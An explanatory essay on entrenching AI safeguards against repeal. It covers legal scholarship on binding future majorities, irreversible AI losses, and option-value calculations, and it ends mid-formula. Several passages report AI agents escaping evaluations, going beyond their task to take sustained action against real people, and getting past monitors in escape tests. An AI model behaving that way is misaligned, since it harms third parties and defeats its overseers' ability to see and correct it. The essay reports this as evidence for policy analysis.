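# Irreversible AI catastrophe as a reason to make safeguards hard to repeal

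## What it means to bind a future majority

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause irreversible disasters, at the extreme human extinction. Legislators can try to reduce this risk with safeguards, meaning legal rules such as a ban on the most dangerous systems, a licence requirement for building them, or a cap on the risk that a developer may impose on everyone else. In a democracy, though, the next legislature can normally repeal what the last one enacted, so a safeguard lasts only until a majority turns against it. Even if that majority is wrong for only a year or two, the result could be a permanent loss. It seems to follow that the people who enact a safeguard should also make it harder to repeal than an ordinary law, which lawyers call entrenchment.

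The objection to entrenchment starts from the same worry about permanent mistakes. Legislators sometimes write bad rules, and a bad rule that nobody can change may do lasting damage. The future majority, meaning the voters or legislators who would have the votes to change the rule, may also know much more about AI than the people who bound it. Both positions draw on a legal debate much older than AI, whose usual examples are budgets, land and the death penalty.

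### The ordinary rule

When two statutes from the same legislature contradict each other and no reading can reconcile them, courts apply the later one. This last-in-time rule makes repeal simple, because a new majority only has to pass a new law to displace the old one. In Dorsey v. United States (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the principle behind the rule, that one Congress's statutes cannot bind a later Congress, which stays free to repeal or modify them.

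The principle that a legislature can't bind its successors came from Britain. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, trace it to the supremacy of Parliament, since a Parliament bound by an earlier one would not be supreme. That reason applies poorly to the United States, where Congress is subject to a written constitution. American lawyers use the principle to distinguish ordinary law, which a majority can change, from constitutional law, which it can't.

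The Supreme Court has enforced the rule that one legislature cannot bind a later one in only a handful of cases. In Newton v. Commissioners (1879), Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature wanted to move the seat. The Court allowed the move. It reasoned that each legislature has the same power to repeal a law as its predecessor had to enact it, "neither more nor less", and must be free to do what the circumstances of its own time require.

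### A park rule that needs two thirds to repeal

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that American law should drop the principle. They built their case on a deliberately small example, in which a legislature bans bicycles from a park and then adds a second provision requiring at least a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban.

As it stands, the device doesn't work, because a later majority that wants to allow bicycles again can repeal the two-thirds provision by simple majority and then repeal the ban. Adding a third provision to protect the second doesn't help, since a simple majority can repeal the third first. Posner and Vermeule stop this regress by making the provision cover itself, so that repealing either the ban or the provision takes two thirds.

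Evasion is a harder problem. The later majority can leave the ban in place but order the park police to ignore cyclists, give everyone who pays the fine a cut in property tax, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule answer that courts routinely deal with disguised conflicts between laws, and that ordinary constitutional provisions have the same weakness. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks entrenchment is impossible, but it is less comforting for someone who wants to protect an AI safeguard, because a licensing rule works only if somebody pays the inspectors and keeps the technical definitions up to date. A majority without the votes for repeal could cut the licensing office's funding, and a court would have trouble calling that a repeal.

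Posner and Vermeule give several reasons a legislature might want to bind its successors. The simplest is that a lender will charge a government less interest if a future government would need a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, to repudiate the loan. Legislators may also want protection from themselves. Members of Congress might all agree that some military bases have to close, but each expects to give in to local voters when the time comes, so they do better to let an outside commission choose. A third reason is that the usual balance between stability and flexibility doesn't suit every subject equally well. Statutes could all expire at the end of a session or be immune to repeal, and the rule that they last until someone repeals them is a compromise. Congress already departs from that rule when it writes a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew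 it. Posner and Vermeule regard entrenchment as the mirror image of a sunset clause and see no good reason to allow one and forbid the other.

In Posner and Vermeule's best-known comparison, the first legislature entrenches nothing but replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles must pay for paving, and may decide that it isn't worth the money. Nobody calls the gravel unconstitutional, yet it keeps bicycles out about as well as the two-thirds clause would. Posner and Vermeule conclude that if one legislature may burden the next by changing the physical world, it may also do so through voting rules. They dispute the history too. Parliament entrenched the treaties of union with Scotland and Ireland, in 1706 and 1800, and although later Parliaments overrode them in places, the protection lasted longer than many constitutions.

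*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is a direct reply, and Doran (2018) sets out its main steps in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*. The constitutional argument relies on the clause that lets each house of Congress determine the rules of its own proceedings. A later Congress would lose that power if an earlier one could impose a two-thirds rule on it. The practical argument bears more directly on AI. Roberts and Chemerinsky warn that entrenchment magnifies the effects of "temporary radical majorities" and slows the law's response when national opinion or economic conditions change. In one of their examples, a narrow majority bans capital punishment, knowing that voters will be angry, and entrenches the ban before the voters can elect replacements. In their view, good government requires each legislature to reassess the need for new policies.

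Doran finds the constitutional arguments on both sides unconvincing, and the one from the proceedings clause circular. An earlier Congress can make lasting procedures only if later Congresses lack full control of their own, and nothing in the clause settles which should yield. Doran cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who compared the puzzle to two ideas of an all-powerful God: one who can never give up any power, and one who can give up omnipotence for good.

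That leaves policy, where Doran thinks the answer depends on the subject. In Doran's view, a binding promise makes sense when a government sells bonds, but flexibility is worth more where conditions keep changing, as in national security. AI safeguards need flexibility because the technology changes from month to month, but there is also a case for making them binding, since the losses at stake may be ones that no later vote could repair.

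In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) defend the traditional rule that a simple majority may not entrench a law, but they would accept entrenchment if the law passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. A safeguard that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal should therefore have taken a two-thirds vote to enact. They argue that the stricter requirement for enactment improves the quality of the laws that pass, which makes up for the added danger of a law that is hard to repeal. The narrow majority in the capital punishment example would fail their test.

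### Degrees of entrenchment

The example so far has been a two-thirds vote, but a law can be protected in milder or harsher ways. Hart distinguished a law that withdraws a subject from legislators altogether from one that leaves them free to act on it but changes the "manner and form" in which they do so. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) quotes the passage, in which Hart mentions a joint sitting of both houses and a popular vote as possible forms. The legal scholar Julian Eule, whose categories Doran reports, added laws that nobody may alter for a fixed period and laws that nobody may alter until a stated event happens. For an AI safeguard, the main options are roughly these, from weakest to strongest.

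| Degree | What a later majority must do to remove the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Win a majority vote in the usual way |
| Compulsory delay | Win the vote, and also wait out a fixed period |
| Supermajority rule | Gather more than half the votes, such as two thirds |
| Two successive legislatures | Win a vote, hold the majority through an election, and win again |
| Constitutional amendment | Complete the constitution's own procedure for changing it |
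| Unamendable clause | Nothing lawful is enough; the majority would have to replace the constitution or break it |

The order is only rough. A coalition that holds 55% of the seats for ten years can satisfy a rule that requires votes in two successive legislatures, but not a two-thirds rule. One that wins 70% of the seats once, during a boom or a panic, can reach two thirds but may be gone before the second legislature votes. Someone who fears a brief enthusiasm for repeal would therefore choose the successive-legislatures rule, while someone who fears a slim but lasting majority would choose the two-thirds rule.

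The US Constitution contains some of the stronger limits on future majorities. An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states. The framers also barred any amendment before 1808 to two clauses, one of which protected the import of enslaved people. They gave each state's equal vote in the Senate a similar protection with no end date, which is still in force.

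For Congress, the entries in the middle of the table are mostly theoretical. Levinson and Sachs report that most constitutional scholars believe a later Congress could ignore a two-thirds repeal clause in a federal statute, and that courts would strike the clause down if they took the case. Doran thinks such a clause would have no effect even if it were constitutional. Each house of Congress judges its own procedure, so a later Congress that passed a repeal by simple majority would make it valid by treating it as valid. That leaves American supporters of an entrenched federal safeguard with a constitutional amendment, or with obstacles that slow a majority without stopping it.

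Doran calls such obstacles soft entrenchment, and they can be very weak. In 2011 Congress capped discretionary spending for each of the next ten years, with automatic cuts if a later Congress exceeded the limit. Later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

### Binding without a legal bar

Other laws have lasted for generations with no formal protection. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, and their main example is Social Security, the American public pension, which Congress could cut by an ordinary vote. Older Americans were not very active or powerful in politics before Social Security gave them benefits to defend and the resources to organise. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

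Levinson and Sachs also imagine a coalition that has won power, wants strict climate regulation, and expects to lose power soon. Its members could seek a constitutional amendment, pass a statute that purports to be unrepealable, or change the election rules to favor their own voters. They could also change who has a stake in the policy by issuing tradeable emissions permits, whose holders would defend the scheme, by pushing polluting firms abroad and out of domestic politics, or by giving wide powers to a friendly agency. Much the same methods apply to AI. A licensing scheme would create auditors and compliance departments whose jobs depend on it, and the licensed companies might come to like a rule that keeps newcomers out. A later majority would keep its full legal power to repeal the scheme, but would face more political resistance if it tried.

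A programme's long life is weak evidence that its designers managed to bind anyone. Levinson and Sachs point out that a law isn't entrenched if it survives because people still want it, and they give the law against homicide as an example. They concede that Social Security might be another, since support for the idea of public pensions may never have fallen.

Governments can also bind their successors through private law. In *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, Serkin gives examples from American local government, including long-term contracts, municipal debt and conservation easements, which are property rights that keep land undeveloped. A later council can often pay to get out, either by breaking the contract or by buying the property back through compulsory purchase. Serkin describes the division of democratic power over time as zero-sum, because a later government loses whatever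 control over its policy an earlier one gains.

### Where AI law stands

Federal pre-emption differs from entrenchment because it binds the states, not a future Congress. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* that in March 2026 the Trump administration proposed that Congress use this power against many state AI laws. Such a statute would bind the states while it stood, but the next Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. Posner and Vermeule note that the clause ranks federal law above state law and has no bearing on a conflict between an earlier and a later federal law. Valid federal law also overrides state constitutions, so pre-emption could defeat a safeguard entrenched at state level.

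State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March 2026, according to a count that Bomboy cites. If a bill becomes an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Such a vote could repeal even the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a "permanent" ban.

One bill, Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026), did seek a constitutional amendment. State senators introduced it in March, and it would have asked voters to add a sentence to the state's free-speech clause saying that the right to speak, write and publish freely does not apply to artificial intelligence. The bill did not address catastrophe. One sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, defended it by citing a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, in which a chatbot company had claimed free-speech protection. Critics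 answered that the clause could also restrict people who use AI to express themselves.

Unusually, the bill would also have given later majorities more room to act, by removing a ground on which people could challenge AI laws in state court. It would mainly have constrained judges. Minnesotans never voted on it. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* page lists a single amendment for the November 2026 ballot, on school funding. The same page notes that leaving an amendment question blank is in effect a no vote, which makes the state's constitution a little harder to change than if only yes and no votes counted.

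### The argument in six premises

The case for entrenching AI safeguards can now be put in steps.

1. Some of the losses that AI could cause are irreversible: no later decision could undo them at any cost people could pay.
2. Safeguards lower the probability of those losses.
3. Later majorities may remove a safeguard that is in fact needed. This is mistaken repeal.
4. Entrenchment makes mistaken repeal less likely.
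5. Keeping a safeguard that is in fact useless or harmful, which is mistaken retention, does less harm than mistaken repeal.
6. A present majority may rightly bind later ones in this way.

The conclusion is that the present majority should entrench its safeguards against AI catastrophe.

A person could accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion. A two-thirds requirement blocks justified repeals as firmly as mistaken ones, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5, which compares the error of blocking a justified repeal with the error of allowing a mistaken one. That comparison has to cover how likely each error is as well as how bad it would be. Premise 6 is a claim about political legitimacy, and its defenders often appeal to precommitment, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly.

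The reply to the case for entrenchment is that correctability, a political community's practical ability to notice and repair a mistaken law, also protects against disaster. The first version of a safeguard may miss the real danger or add to it, and entrenchment weakens the ability to correct it just when people need that ability. A badly made rule that nobody can change may also do permanent harm.

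## Which AI losses would be irreversible

Premise 1 is the claim that AI could cause losses that no later decision could undo, whatever resources people had. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can have the oil during those years. If premise 1 used that standard, a law that delayed a useful AI system for a year would also do irreversible harm, and the premise would support repealing safeguards as much as entrenching them.

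Sunstein, an American legal scholar, finds two narrower meanings worth keeping. One is the loss of flexibility. In an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, officials must decide whether to open a redwood forest to logging before they know the costs and benefits. If they wait, they can still log it next year, but once they log it they can't choose again. The extra value of waiting, which comes from keeping the choice open, is called option value. The other meaning is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger don't think any amount of money would make up for it. Sunstein adds that unique things aren't infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), a later article, applies both meanings to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

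A permanent loss may not matter much. Losing wisdom teeth is irreversible, to use Sunstein's example, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. People can often restore a damaged forest if they are willing to pay, so it is more useful to ask how much reversing a loss would cost and how long it would take.

For entrenchment, it also matters whether anyone remains who could decide differently. After loggers clear a forest, the government that let them do it can still protect the next one. Ordinary deaths show why this condition is separate from Sunstein's two. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent many of those deaths. Death is final and nobody can replace the person who died, so delaying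 superintelligence may cause losses that are both irreversible and unique. The people who live through the delay can still end it, however, whereas nobody would survive extinction to change the policy that led to it. The deaths from delay are just as bad, but they leave a political community able to correct its policy, and opponents of entrenchment rely on that ability.

### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

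Writers on these risks call the worst losses existential catastrophes. In an influential 2002 definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if an adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) follows Ord and includes futures in which people survive but can never escape a drastically worse condition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is stricter and includes only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero.

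These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose machines make every important decision and keep people comfortable. Ord's definition might count that as a catastrophe, depending on what humanity's potential was, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's would not. A legislature would struggle to apply a test that depends on judging humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is more concrete and separates extinction from two outcomes that people could survive. In irreversible collapse, survivors permanently lack the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic way of regaining it, even if they stay prosperous.

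The usual explanation for why people who were still alive could never recover their influence is lock-in, a state of society that has become practically impossible to change. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warned that advanced AI could let one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how this could happen in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. AI that could do the work of officials and soldiers would remove most of these causes. A regime could store its goals digitally, correct any copying errors, and have AI systems check one another against the original. If it also had overwhelming military power, outsiders couldn't overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman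 conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any goal for millions of years.

They argue only that this would be technically feasible. Somebody would first have to gain dominance, and would need AI that reliably kept the goals it was given. Research that makes AI more obedient lowers the risk that people lose control of it, but also makes permanent rule easier for whoever commands it.

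Lock-in can be good as well as bad. *State space of x-risk trajectories* treats both stable good futures and stable bad ones as absorbing states, which a process never leaves once it enters them. The mechanisms for enforcing a safeguard could also produce lock-in.

### Sorting the harms

The table applies these tests to six harms that people attribute to AI. The times and costs are rough.

| Harm | What people could repair | Time and cost | Who could still decide differently |
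|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an AI agent, later contained | Computer systems and passwords, but not the secrecy of copied data | Weeks or months; mostly staff time | Everyone |
| Mass job loss | Incomes fairly soon, careers and local economies slowly | Years or decades; heavy public spending | Everyone |
| Release of model weights | Some of the damage from misuse, but nobody can recall the copies | Defence costs with no end date | Everyone |
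| Permanent rule by a small group using AI | Nothing, if it really is permanent | No price that the ruled could pay | The rulers |
| Permanent loss of human control | Nothing, if it really is permanent | No price that people could pay | No human |
| Human extinction | Nothing | No one left to pay | No one |

Recent attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, give some idea of how repair works. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes how agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026 and reached real systems, after which AI companies quickly tightened security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discusses its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff had given agents internet access to test their hacking ability,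 and the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported this in August, paused its riskiest tests, added real-time monitoring and controls on internet access, and resumed most testing by 1 October. The people targeted may have suffered lasting harm, but AISI never lost the ability to stop the tests and change how it ran them.

Mass job loss would take longer to repair. A government can replace lost income within months if voters agree to pay, but retraining takes years, and some towns that lost their main industry have stayed poor for decades. A 58-year-old clerk may never get a career back. Still, people could vote to raise taxes, restrict automation or reverse whatever policy had failed. Job loss comes closer to fitting premise 1 if people also lose their political influence, perhaps because governments no longer need their labour or their taxes,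 but then the irreversible loss is the loss of influence.

The term "loss of control" covers both reversible and irreversible outcomes. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions differ on whether people could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report and a consensus statement from Singapore describe situations with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues rated 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, then divided them into three degrees. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is extinction. Of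 the three, only strict loss of control fits premise 1. Permanent disempowerment would also fit, but Stix and colleagues leave it out of their scheme because it is so uncertain.

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. They argue that companies that keep slow human decision-makers will lose business to companies that don't, so people will hand over more and more decisions even if each of them would prefer not to. Meanwhile, machine abilities would grow much faster than human ones, leaving people less and less able to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, arguing that delegation doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Growiec and Prettner have a good argument that recovery gets harder the longer people wait, but whether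 it ever becomes impossible depends on how much people hand over before they try.

Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible loss, but it is hard to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Bostrom thinks that even if somebody deployed a superintelligence with the wrong goals, it is far from certain that everyone would die.

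### Steps that nobody can take back

The release of model weights differs from the other losses in the table because it is irreversible but may not itself hurt anyone. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy and run it. A developer who regrets the release can't get those copies back, so the loss of flexibility is complete. The release makes later harms more likely, perhaps including an existential catastrophe, but people can still reduce the probability of those harms afterwards by fixing vulnerable software or restricting access to dangerous materials.

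Suppose a release raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.2%, and better defences bring it back to 1% two years later. The release can't be undone, but the added risk lasts two years. If the catastrophe happens in that time, the loss is final. That is a reason to take the release seriously, but a much weaker one than if the release made the catastrophe certain.

A step can also be hard to reverse for psychological reasons. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, about a law that requires federal officials to study environmental effects before they approve a project. Breyer held that officials who decide without the study cause a distinct harm, an increased risk of environmental damage, because once they have started building, they are reluctant to tear the project down even if a later study gives them good reason to. Similarly, a government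 that built its tax office or army around an AI system before testing it properly could be very unlikely to withdraw the system, even though it had the legal power to do so.

Restricting the release of weights may also achieve little on its own. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a country that stops its companies from releasing weights delays public access to similar abilities by a few months, unless developers elsewhere face the same rule.

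### Danger from time and danger from advances

Whether a risk is a state risk or a step risk affects how much a temporary repeal could matter. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that Ord calls this kind of risk a transition risk.

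AI can also create state risk. If existing models could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the danger would accumulate each year that those models stayed in use, even if nobody built a better one. Building a much more capable system would add a separate danger, that the new system could not be controlled. A ban on more capable systems prevents that step while it is in force, but does not reduce the danger from models already in use. Bostrom warns that a pause could prolong the world's exposure to those models by delaying more advanced AI that might have helped reduce the danger.

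Suppose a later majority repeals a safeguard, realises its mistake, and restores it after a year. If the safeguard limited a state risk, people faced roughly one extra year of that risk. If it blocked a dangerous step, a developer may have taken that step during the year, possibly causing a loss that restoring the law can't repair. The worry that a majority could do permanent damage by being wrong for only a year or two is therefore strongest for safeguards against dangerous steps.

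In Binder's model, people should keep postponing the step as long as the relative increase in the chance of taking it safely is greater than the background risk over the same period. If that chance is 80% today and would be 81.6% next year, the relative increase is 2%, so a year's delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of some other existential catastrophe during the year is below about 2%.

Bostrom's 2026 paper does a similar calculation from the point of view of people alive today, with ordinary death as the background risk. It assumes an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because of better medicine. Compared with never building it, immediate launch increases expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If waiting makes the launch safer, the best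 delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Take safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year. With a starting risk of 20% the best delay is about eight months, and with a starting risk of 50% it is a little over nine years.

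These results depend heavily on whose losses count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who might be born later, who account for most of what extinction would destroy. Someone who gives them much weight would accept a far longer delay. Still, the calculation shows that avoiding an irreversible loss does not always justify every sacrifice.

The speed of an advance can also matter, because a slower one may give people more time to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay, co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The essay argues that moving toward superintelligence more slowly would reduce several dangers, including loss of control and the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

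### How likely is loss of control?

Nobody can measure the probability that people will permanently lose control of AI, so existing estimates are judgments. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects several older ones. Ord put the chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%. In one survey, experts on average gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would cause such a catastrophe, and in another the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These estimates aren't comparable, because an extremely bad outcome might be recoverable and a few very worried experts can pull an average well above the median.

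Opinion is still divided. Bostrom cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner report that others, often economists, think both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* assumes that loss of control is realistic, and concedes that readers who find the worry silly will think costly precautions are silly too. Stix and colleagues give no number, but they think it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat, partly because even AI with the right goals could malfunction. Their prediction includes threats that people could contain.

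There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people can still see what AI systems are doing. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), which covers AISI's tests of advanced models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. It also reports that when testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their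 actions.

These results make it more likely that a dangerous system would go unnoticed until it had done harm. They don't show that today's systems would try to take control unprompted, or that they could keep it if people fought back. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. The incidents of summer 2026 are also mixed evidence. Agents did things their operators hadn't intended, but people found out and tightened security. Verma worries that the ability to detect such behaviour hasn't kept pace with what the agents can do. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI likewise says that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices.

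The evidence supports treating permanent loss of control as a real possibility, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Premise 1 requires only that AI could cause such a loss, so the evidence is enough to support it.

### What premise 1 covers

Few of the harms people expect from AI meet the standard of irreversibility. Extinction does, and so does a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild. Rule by AI, or by a small group that uses it, also meets the standard if it is permanent, which is the hardest part to establish in advance. Job losses and contained cyberattacks can be terrible, but they don't meet it, because a political community would survive them and could change its laws.

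Premise 1 therefore doesn't support many AI laws, including the proposed Minnesota amendment. Its sponsor cited a teenager's death, which was an irreversible and unique loss, but Minnesotans can still change the law in response. A ban on releasing model weights is an intermediate case, because its supporters can appeal to premise 1 only if they show how a release might lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and why later defences would probably fail to prevent it.

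## Option value and what it implies about repeal

Economists have worked out the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more. Their work gives a good reason to hold back from a dangerous step in AI development, but it supports making a safeguard hard to repeal only with further assumptions about how a later majority would use the power to repeal it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

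The idea comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that planners could either preserve or develop, the problem behind Sunstein's redwood example. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both concluded that planners who treat an uncertain future benefit as certain to equal its average make irreversible choices too often, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. This is true even of planners who don't mind risk.

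A small example shows how it works. People can take an irreversible step now or one period later. With probability 0.1 the step is dangerous and causes a loss of 100. Otherwise it is safe and pays 10 in each of two periods, so they get 20 if they act now and 10 if they act a period later. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Never acting is worth 0, so a planner who compared only those two choices would go ahead. But suppose researchers will find out during the first period whether the step is dangerous. A planner who waits can then take a safe step and abandon a dangerous one, which is worth

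0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better than acting now, but only by 1. It gives up a nine-in-ten chance of a benefit of 10, which is worth 9 on average, and avoids an expected loss of 10. If the probability of danger were below one in eleven, acting now would be better.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states the general result. Let a be the later payoff from taking the step and b the later payoff from not taking it, both uncertain today. A planner who will learn the payoffs before choosing can expect E[max(a, b)], the average of whichever payoff turns out to be better. A planner who must choose without knowing them can expect max(E[a], E[b]), the better of the two averages. Option value is the first quantity minus the second, and it can't be negative because the second is never larger. In the example, an informed planner can expect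 9 in the second period. An uninformed planner would expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from acting, so would do nothing and get 0. By this measure, the option value is 9.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In Fisher's summary of their basic case, a firm can spend a fixed sum on a widget factory before it knows whether the price of widgets will rise or fall, but it can't get the money back if the price falls. The opportunity to build therefore resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. Building now uses up the option, and Dixit and Pindyck argue that the firm should count the lost option as part of the factory's cost. A factory that only just covers its other costs on average therefore isn't worth building yet.

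Their measure is the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice the planner could commit to today. In the example, that is 9 − 8 = 1. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, and they agree whenever an uninformed planner would also have held back. Here the uninformed planner would have acted at once, so the first measure gives 9 and theirs gives 1. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Traeger showing that the two are distinct but related. The smaller figure measures how much a legislature gains by waiting.

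Few people have tried to measure option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. The same is probably true of AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% will disagree about most safeguards, even if both carefully account for the value of waiting.

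### What waiting has to teach

Waiting is worth 9 in the example only because researchers learn the truth. If they learned nothing, the planner would face the same gamble a period later with less to gain from it, and waiting would be worth 0. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states more generally that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later, or expect the action to become more beneficial.

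The information also has to be reliable. Suppose tests detect a dangerous step with probability s and never flag a safe one as dangerous. If people take the step whenever the tests find nothing, waiting is worth 9 − 10(1 − s), which is better than acting now only if the tests catch more than nine dangerous steps in ten. AISI has found that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a problem for a policy that relies on testing to show when a delay can safely end.

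The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But much of what people know about AI has come from building and using it. If the only way to learn whether a step is dangerous is to take it, a ban preserves the option of taking it later, but people will know no more about the danger when they decide.

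A limited trial may solve this problem. Suppose people can take the step at one tenth of its size in the first period, with one tenth of the benefit or loss, and learn the truth that way. The trial itself is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and the informed choice afterwards is worth 9, for a total of 8.9. That is better than acting at full scale now and almost as good as waiting for free information. A trial works only if the harm shrinks along with it, which is a reasonable assumption for a faulty medical chatbot but not for a system that might escape human control and copy itself.

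### Adding a later majority

In the analysis so far, whoever waits also makes the later decision. In a democracy, those may be different people. Suppose the legislature bans the step for now, researchers announce during the first period whether it is dangerous, and a new majority then decides whether to repeal the ban.

If the step is safe, repeal is justified. A two-thirds rule may still block it, because a minority distrusts the research or profits from the ban. Let e be the probability that this happens. Waiting is then worth

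9(1 − e),

which falls below 8 once e passes one ninth. At that point the legislature would have done better to allow the step immediately, even without knowing whether it was dangerous. The value of waiting came from being able to act on good news, and the two-thirds rule has taken too much of that ability away.

An ordinary law has the opposite weakness. A majority can repeal it easily when the step turns out to be safe, but can also repeal it when researchers have shown the step to be dangerous. Let r be the probability of repeal in that case. Since the step is dangerous one time in ten and then costs 100, waiting under an ordinary law is worth

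9 − 10r.

This falls below 8 once r exceeds 0.1, so a legislature that expected its successors to ignore a clear warning more than one time in ten would gain nothing by waiting for one.

### A test for entrenchment

Any real law is open to both errors. Useless statutes sometimes survive because nobody gets round to repealing them, and a large enough majority can repeal a needed safeguard in spite of a two-thirds rule. What matters is how much entrenchment changes each error. Whichever way the legislature writes the law, its value is

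(1 − p) × B × (1 − e) − p × L × r.

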